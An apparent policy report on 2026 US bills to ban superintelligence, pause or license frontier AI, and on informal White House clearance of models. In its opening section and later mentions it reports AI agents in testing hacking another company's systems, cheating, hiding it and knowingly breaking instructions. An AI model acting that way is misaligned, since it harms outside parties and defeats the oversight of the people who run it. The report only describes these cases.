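The sponsors quote some of the messages, including "We should obey collective". The messages are alarming but are poor evidence of what the agents would do elsewhere, because language models easily produce dramatic text. The agents' actions are better evidence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents tried to hide the cheating and told one another they were breaking their instructions. By the sponsors' account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. That summer, Anthropic and Meta also admitted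 that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

The July breach happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented it. A ban or pause on development would cover it.

### One bill, three kinds of rule

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. The bill contains a ban, a moratorium and a licensing system, each with a different scope.

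- **The ban.** Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence, or a system that shows any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It has no end date.
- **The moratorium.** Work on "advanced" AI stops at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold as the EU's upper tier.
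- **The licence.** After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

The moratorium's threshold is low for 2026. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that much computing, so the pause would stop work on models weaker than GPT-4, which the 2023 letter treated as its ceiling. The moratorium is easier to apply than the ban because developers can tell in advance whether a model would cross the threshold.

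### Whether today's models are already illegal

Definitions of superintelligence vary a great deal, even among people who want to restrict it.

| Source | What counts | Would a leading model of late 2026 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | AI that works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains and could modify itself to get round human control | Arguable |
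| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Probably |
| Bill as introduced, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Arguable |
| The bill's precursor clause | AI with any one of six listed traits | Yes |

The 2025 bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* would have the government assess, rather than ban, systems that meet all three of its tests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines a wider category because a system has to meet only one of two tests.

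The sponsors narrowed their main definition in the three weeks between the summary and the bill. The summary's "match or exceed" wording would have banned a system that merely equals people. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can reason as well as a human, so the earlier wording could have outlawed it on the day of the announcement. The introduced bill covers only systems that do better than humans, but it doesn't specify which humans. A 2026 model beats a typical adult at most written tasks, but it doesn't beat the best specialist in every field. A court would also have to decide which tasks to count when judging "most" tasks, and a list of exam questions would give a different result from a list that included running a kitchen.

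The precursor clause makes these questions nearly irrelevant. It covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the six it lists include:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

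Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release says today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Outside evidence supports this. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period that ended in October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The July breach is evidence that today's models can hack and deceive. The ban's test also depends on what a model can do, so a model that can write a convincing lie but refuses to would presumably fail it.

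Under the text, no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" such a system, inside a company or outside it. On the plain wording, a graduate student who downloads a free model that is good at finding software flaws possesses a banned system. Because the criminal penalties cover recklessness, she could be liable if she knew of the risk and went ahead. Prosecutors are unlikely to start with her, but the clause has no exception for her. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of the moratorium, which has a computing threshold, but the precursor ban seems to have none.

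The sponsors' documents also describe the traits differently. In their first summary, the new agency supervises "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a developer could fix a model and keep it. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Under the bill itself, a warning sign is enough to make the system illegal. From the summaries alone, a reader would expect a ban on a future technology and closer supervision of the present one.

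Some supporters may want the text to outlaw current models. Sanders says the companies are losing control of what they have already built, which would be a reason to outlaw it. But then the pause would add little, since most of the models it would freeze would be permanently illegal anyway, and the department's duty to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" might begin with products that people use every day. If the sponsors didn't intend this, they could have a listed trait trigger a government review instead of making it a crime.

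### Penalties and the end of the pause

An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the British maximum for implanting an edited embryo and nearly three times the Chinese one. The sponsors compare this sentence with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or revokes its right to operate.

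According to Stan, the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The condition in the first summary was that the department be "up and running", which is easier to satisfy. Government departments almost always have vacancies, so an opponent of AI development could argue in court for years that the condition had not been met.

The larger weakness is that the condition for ending the pause depends on the president. The president nominates the department's leaders, and they write its rules. An administration that wanted to end the pause, as Trump's would, could quickly fill the posts with sympathetic officials and issue weak rules, while one that wanted it to last could leave posts empty. The Senate could refuse to confirm the nominees, but that would only prolong the pause. If Congress somehow enacted the bill over Trump's veto, he would still have considerable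 control over when the pause ended. Sponsors who distrust the president might have done better to tie the end of the pause to a technical test, or to require Congress to approve the rules.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's supporters include employees of the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present course. The progressive wing of the Democratic Party wants superintelligence to be an issue in the next presidential campaign. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying,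 "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

Other Democrats have preferred regulation. In the same weeks, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents, though Common Dreams notes that the guidelines are voluntary.

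On the right, Bannon attended an AI conference in September at which Sanders spoke, and the two have joined in opposing data centres. Trump firmly opposes the restraint they want. He has also resisted the milder oversight that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk have requested. The heads of the largest AI companies therefore want more oversight than the president does, but less than the bill would impose.

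The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, declined to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He takes the danger seriously too, and three weeks earlier had urged Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to reach an enforceable deal to end the AI race. Some critics of the industry reject the premise instead. They think talk of apocalypse advertises the technology's power, and that lawmakers should address the harm it does now.

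### China, enforcement and lost benefits

Trump opposes restraint, arguing that the United States leads China and should stay ahead. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September. Some people in the technology industry made a narrower objection to Casar, that a mandatory American pause should wait for an international agreement. Sanders replies that when a car is speeding towards a cliff, the only sensible thing is to brake.

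Which side is right depends on the main danger. If it is that nobody can control a superintelligent system, there is no advantage in building one first, and the United States gains by stopping even if China does not. If such a system would obey its makers, a country that stops alone gives its rival a military advantage. Supporters of a pause assume the first case, and opponents assume the second. A government unsure which is true has reason to want both countries to stop, but the bill would stop American work immediately and leave negotiation for later. A pause that took effect when China accepted matching limits would answer the industry's objection, but it would also let China decide whether the pause began.

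The pause is easier to enforce than the ban. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide and whose owners know how much computing they sell. The threshold will become outdated, though, as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The precursor traits are a worse legal test because nobody can be sure which ones a model has until it exists, so a company could commit the offence by finishing a training run. Abroad, the bill relies on export controls, cooperation with allies and future treaties, none of which would place inspectors in Chinese data centres.

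*Reason* objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 also acted on a potential risk, so the objection isn't decisive by itself, but it is stronger when the banned technology is already useful. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. Under the pause, a specialised program for predicting how proteins fold could continue if it fell below the threshold, while research that depended on the newest general models would have to use older ones or stop. Supporters reply that a pause would only delay most of these benefits, whereas a loss of control could be permanent. That is a good argument for a pause with a credible end, but a weaker one for the precursor ban, which has no such end.

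### Talks between governments

Xi was in Washington on a state visit the week the bill was introduced, and Sanders urged Trump to work with him on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would be harder to get than safety standards but more useful, because without them neither country could verify that the other had paused.

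Trump had told the UN General Assembly days earlier that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration then reached a voluntary domestic accord with AI companies on 29 September. The red-lines campaign asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but given current US policy, governments will almost certainly miss that date.

Britain is trying a softer approach that includes neither a pause nor a ban, which may make it more acceptable to Washington. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 decides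 by consensus, as the weapons talks in Geneva do, so the United States, China and Russia would all have to accept the wording. That could weaken "human oversight" as it did "meaningful human control".

### After the midterm elections

The Sanders–Casar bill, now numbered S. 5493, has not had a vote in either chamber. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even in a Democratic Senate, it would need 60 votes to advance and would then face Trump's veto.

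Casar has already moved towards a narrower proposal. In November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The ban would apply "until we have better control on the situation", which makes it a moratorium with no end date and no one assigned to decide when that condition is met.

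When asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A definition will be difficult to write because engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments. A drafter would have to specify how much of that work a person must still direct and how an inspector could check this.

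## Proposals to license frontier AI and the informal clearance system of 2026

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would require AI companies to hold a charter, which is a licence. On 16 May 2023, three years before their proposal, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from developers that broke its safety standards. Congress has never voted on such a system. In June 2026, however, without any new law, the Trump administration got Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to delay one.

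### From licences to audits

Four months after Altman's testimony, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. Companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. The senators never turned the framework into a full bill. Critics, many of them from start-ups and open-source projects, said a licence would protect the companies rich enough to get one, including Altman's. Altman later changed his mind, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

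Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require a test rather than a licence. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Energy Department what it needed to test the model, and could not release it without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated could apparently release a model that tested badly. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation a year later.

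In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch", for advanced AI systems. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote. Within days, the Senate blocked an attempt to speed up the bill, according to *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026). A kill switch stops a model that is already running, so it does not act as a check before release.

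The House produced the most detailed plan. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they had not yet introduced as a bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan described it as "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report accidents, much as California does.

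The only licence in the draft is for auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would issue it to "independent verification organizations", and every large developer would have to hire one. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these auditors would judge twice a year whether the developer's precautions were adequate, a judgment the Illinois audit does not include.

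Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but also noted in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was unclear about what would happen to a developer if the auditor found its precautions inadequate.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

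- Every developer of such a model publishes a report with each release and reports serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also registers with the Commerce Department, publishes and follows a safety framework, and pays for a yearly audit of its compliance.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are good enough.

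"Good enough" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with a real chance of killing thousands of people could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Developers pay the auditors who make this judgement. Bullock expects that arrangement to set off a race to the bottom in Illinois, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. The federal bill offers some protection against this because it would require the department to revoke the licence of an auditor who missed serious weaknesses. The bill itself does not fine developers that ignore an auditor's advice, though regulations under it might.

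The bill also defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counts the theft of a model or the loss of control over it even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

The bill's strongest power belongs to the commerce secretary. Suppose the secretary believes that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen.

1. The secretary serves a provisional order that stops the developer from training, releasing or internally using the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
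2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must by then have made a written finding and issued a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding.
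5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. Before that, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The power resembles a product recall more than a licence, because a developer may release a model even if it cannot show that the model is safe, and the model stays lawful until the secretary acts.

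| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Capability above a set level | Get a licence and meet safety standards | A new agency |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Get a licence | An independent oversight body |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Submit to federal tests | The Energy Department, but only if the developer does not take part |
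| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; undergo audits twice a year | Nobody clearly |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by size | Publish reports; undergo audits | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Kennedy's bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI systems | Install an emergency shut-off | The main duty concerns shutdown, not release |
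| Senate Commerce Committee draft, September 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and prove it on request | The federal government |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Frontier developers | Give a federal board the model 45 days before release | The board, through enforceable standards |

### Federal duties in exchange for a freeze on state laws

In return for these duties, the House bills would free developers from state rules on the same subjects. Many companies dislike the prospect of fifty sets of rules, and Republican leaders tend to agree. In 2025 those leaders tried to block state rules without imposing the duties. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years.

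Seventeen Republican governors objected to the freeze. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, but abandoned it because she feared it would weaken laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the defeat to opposition among Republicans.

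The policy analyst Dean Ball had instead drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which offered a three-year "national learning period" without a patchwork of state rules in exchange for transparency duties on frontier developers. The Trump administration sent Congress its own outline for a national law in March 2026. Within a week, Republicans were disagreeing about AI's effect on voters and children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

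The Great American AI Act draft adopted Ball's exchange. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock thinks courts would read those words broadly. California once banned the sale of certain pig meat, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots interact with children could be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft would also have blocked future state laws through 2029, when AI may be far more dangerous. Bullock considers this enough to make the whole draft harmful as written.

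Neither party rallied behind the bill. House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats wanted stronger duties or a narrower freeze on state laws, while Republicans like Roy opposed a federal freeze, so concessions to one group might not have won over the other.

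Bullock had suggested that Congress displace only the kinds of state law that it replaced. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It blocks state rules for developers on outside audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks, but leaves alone child-protection laws and laws that do not single out AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

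The new freeze is stricter in one respect, since it has no end date. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" but does not specify whether a law passed before the bill counts as new. A state could arguably still forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. Legislators in California and New York once voted for bans of this kind.

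Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it affects only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse on 3 January.

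### The June order, Anthropic and OpenAI

While the House negotiated, the executive branch acted alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" in which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, with the National Security Agency testing how well they hack. This went further than Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which mainly required reports from developers and cloud companies and which Trump had come to office promising to repeal. Trump's order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

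Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. In practice this meant withdrawing the models from everyone, presumably because a public service cannot easily check each user's nationality. Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable and notes that the company had no formal way to contest the decision beforehand. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

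On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had asked for this. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

The administration finished its testing framework in early August and kept it secret. Democrats in Congress were still asking for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In November, The Information found that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

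### Whether this is licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank says the government now sets the standards for new models, chooses who sees them early and decides when the public gets them. Bullock, who is less hostile to the administration, also calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

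Anthropic's case resembles the withdrawal of a licence, and OpenAI's looks like waiting for one. But no law required OpenAI to wait, and the June order expressly stated that it created no such duty. The administration can also say that it used export controls on one company over a particular danger and lifted them within three weeks. The centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

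These are fair legal points, but they are little help in predicting how a company would behave. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best products off the market. The two cases do not show what would happen to a company that refused, but a sensible executive would not risk it. "Informal clearance" seems the best description of the system. It can delay a release as a licence would, but it lacks the features that make a licence tolerable to an applicant, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Unlike British clinics that want to perform mitochondrial donation, an AI company outside the government's confidence does not know what it will be asked.

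Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The centre imagines an administration holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested, but offers no evidence that this has happened. It notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", which gives Anthropic reason to doubt that it will be treated neutrally.

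The FRONTIER Act would replace the informal system with emergency orders. These would be the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the secretary could have kept Anthropic's models offline for longer than the actual 19 days, and no ordinary court challenge would have been possible in the first weeks. But the secretary would have had to state reasons, notify Congress within three days and grant a hearing.

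The clause applies only when the danger is a main or substantial reason for an action, and the bill measures catastrophe, as California does, by deaths, injuries and property damage. An official who justified an export control by the need to keep technology from China could therefore claim that the clause did not apply.

### 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the leading AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the text released that day makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump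 answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards exist. The House bills also rely mainly on outside auditors, but would require them by law, whereas the accord's deadlines rest on the companies' promises.

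Earlier on the day of the lunch, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a new bill that had not yet been numbered. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

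Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

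Cruz's objection alone does not show how a vote would have gone, and he did not oppose all federal rules. For weeks he had been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI was the most supportive of the large developers (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

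That plan would have put more of the burden of proof on developers than the FRONTIER Act does. But on the morning of the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November elections. Republicans were also split over testing. Hawley called for mandatory tests before release in a newspaper article that day, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised only that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel".

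In October the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will run the committee from January but will still need Republican votes to pass a bill. Cruz, for one, wants limits on state laws in return for his vote.

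## What the earlier cases predict for a pause and for a licence

On 3 January 2027 every bill to pause, ban or license frontier AI will lapse. Sponsors will have to start again in a Senate with 56 Democrats, under a president who can veto whatever passes. The forecasts here run to January 2029, when both the new Congress and Donald Trump's term end. They are rough judgements based on the six earlier fights, which are too few to give exact odds. "Very unlikely" means less than one chance in twenty, "unlikely" means at most one in four, and "likely" means at least two in three.

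| | Pause on frontier training | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block it? | 41 senators; the president; in practice also China | 41 senators; the president | 41 senators; the president, who already runs an informal version |
| Does the state want the technology? | Yes | Yes, if it can control it | Yes, and a licence would let officials see each model first |
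| Is it already in use? | Yes | Superintelligence, no; the bill's warning signs, yes | Yes |
| How sharp is the definition? | Sharp, because it counts computing, but it dates quickly | Vague | Sharp about who must apply, vague about what is safe enough |
| Was there a shocking event? | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | The same attack, less directly | The same attack, and the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos |
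| What do developers want? | A pause if their rivals pause too | Some employees want a ban; company heads ask for less | Testing and audits more than licences |
| Could supporters go elsewhere? | To the companies, and to talks with China | To treaty talks and the 2028 election campaign | To the states and the White House |

### A pause on frontier training

Congress is very unlikely to order a pause that binds every developer. The 1974 pause stopped two kinds of experiment that had no commercial use yet, whereas roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. None of the six earlier technologies was nearly as important to the market. Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction had no Senate cosponsors a month after he introduced it (Legisletter, *S. 4214*, 2026).

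The coalition for a pause is broader than it was in 2023. It includes progressives, some of Steve Bannon's populists and people who build the models. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, and Sam Altman says OpenAI helped shape its wording. But company heads attach a condition to their support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes two of them from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too. That condition gives China much the same power over an American pause that Russia had over the weapons talks in Geneva.

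A likely compromise would fund preparations for a pause but leave the pause itself for later. It might direct officials to define a trigger, open talks with China and work out how to detect secret training. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill already contains part of this, since it calls for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously, according to LegisLetter. American developers are unlikely to agree to slow down together, but that is more likely than a law requiring a pause. Individual companies will probably pause training briefly after accidents, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

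The forecast is wrong if a law or an agreement with China stops all developers from training models above some threshold for three months or more.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

A ban with wording close to September's is also very unlikely, because it would still have to get past the 60-vote rule and the veto.

The bill also lost people who might have supported a similar one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposed it within hours of its announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. He recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build systems beyond the current frontier only if they "can demonstrate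 with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have enough control over them. This is a licence with a very high standard, and Marcus thinks the prospect of approval would push companies to do the safety work.

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Ro Khanna announced a narrower one, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the ban is temporary and part of a wider regulatory bill. Casar also proposed a narrower "skinny bill" in November.

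The bans on blinding lasers and edited babies suggest that a narrow ban can pass if nobody influential loses a working tool. A ban on AI self-improvement would no longer meet that condition. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, so a law capping AI's share at half would have put the company in breach from the first day. A ban that spared current practice would be easier to pass but would change little at first, and even that is unlikely before 2029. Governments will probably agree to a non-binding declaration that humans must keep control of AI, which Britain is already seeking through the G20.

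If Congress bans a kind of system that a large American company already sells or relies on, the earlier cases will have been a bad guide.

### A licence before release

Licensing has the best prospects because the government would benefit from it. Security agencies want to use frontier models but fear what the models can do to their networks, and requiring developers to submit each model before release would let the agencies examine it early.

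Even so, a law that forbids release until an authority approves it is unlikely. Start-ups and open-source developers would fight it, most large developers would prefer tests, and Ted Cruz has already objected to giving officials that much discretion. There is about an even chance that Congress will require developers to submit models for testing and let an official temporarily block a dangerous release. Such a bill would probably include outside auditors, access to models for 30 to 45 days, and a freeze on state laws covering the same ground. The freeze is the clause most likely to defeat the bill, as a dispute over the same question helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills in 1978. Until Congress acts, informal clearance will likely continue, because it needs no vote.

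This prediction would be wrong if Congress required every frontier model to get approval from a new authority, or if the leading companies went back to releasing models without showing them to the government first.

A licence is very unlikely in the EU, because the Commission can already take a model off the market and lawmakers have lately been delaying the AI Act's duties.

### The Sanders–Casar bill after bargaining

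If a committee chairman takes up the bill in 2027 and bargains until it has 60 votes and a president willing to sign, precedent suggests it would change in eight ways.

1. **The definition shrinks.** The ban covers only a system that designs, trains and deploys a more capable successor without a person approving each step. The six warning signs become grounds for a government review. The laser protocol likewise covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and the European Commission can move a model into its stricter tier on the strength of test results.
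2. **The government exempts itself.** Neither the ban nor the pause applies to work for defence and intelligence agencies, including work by contractors. The AI Act's national-security exclusion has the same reach.
3. **Fewer companies qualify.** The threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and only companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the full duties. California made the same kind of change to SB 53, lifting its revenue line from $100 million.
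4. **The pause gets a date.** It ends after 180 days, whether or not the regulator has written its rules. California's ban on facial recognition in police cameras had a fixed end, and its supporters could not renew it.
5. **A filing replaces the charter.** A developer submits its safety plan and test results 45 days before release, and may go ahead unless the commerce secretary objects. American drug trials start on the same principle, 30 days after a company applies to the FDA.
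6. **The new department disappears.** The testing office in the Commerce Department does the work. Edward Kennedy's commission on recombinant DNA never came into being, and California's legislature dropped a new state office from SB 1047 before passing it.
7. **Penalties fall.** Fines replace the corporate death penalty, and prison remains only for people who wilfully defy an order. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.
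8. **States lose some power.** Federal law displaces state rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure, as the FRONTIER Act would.

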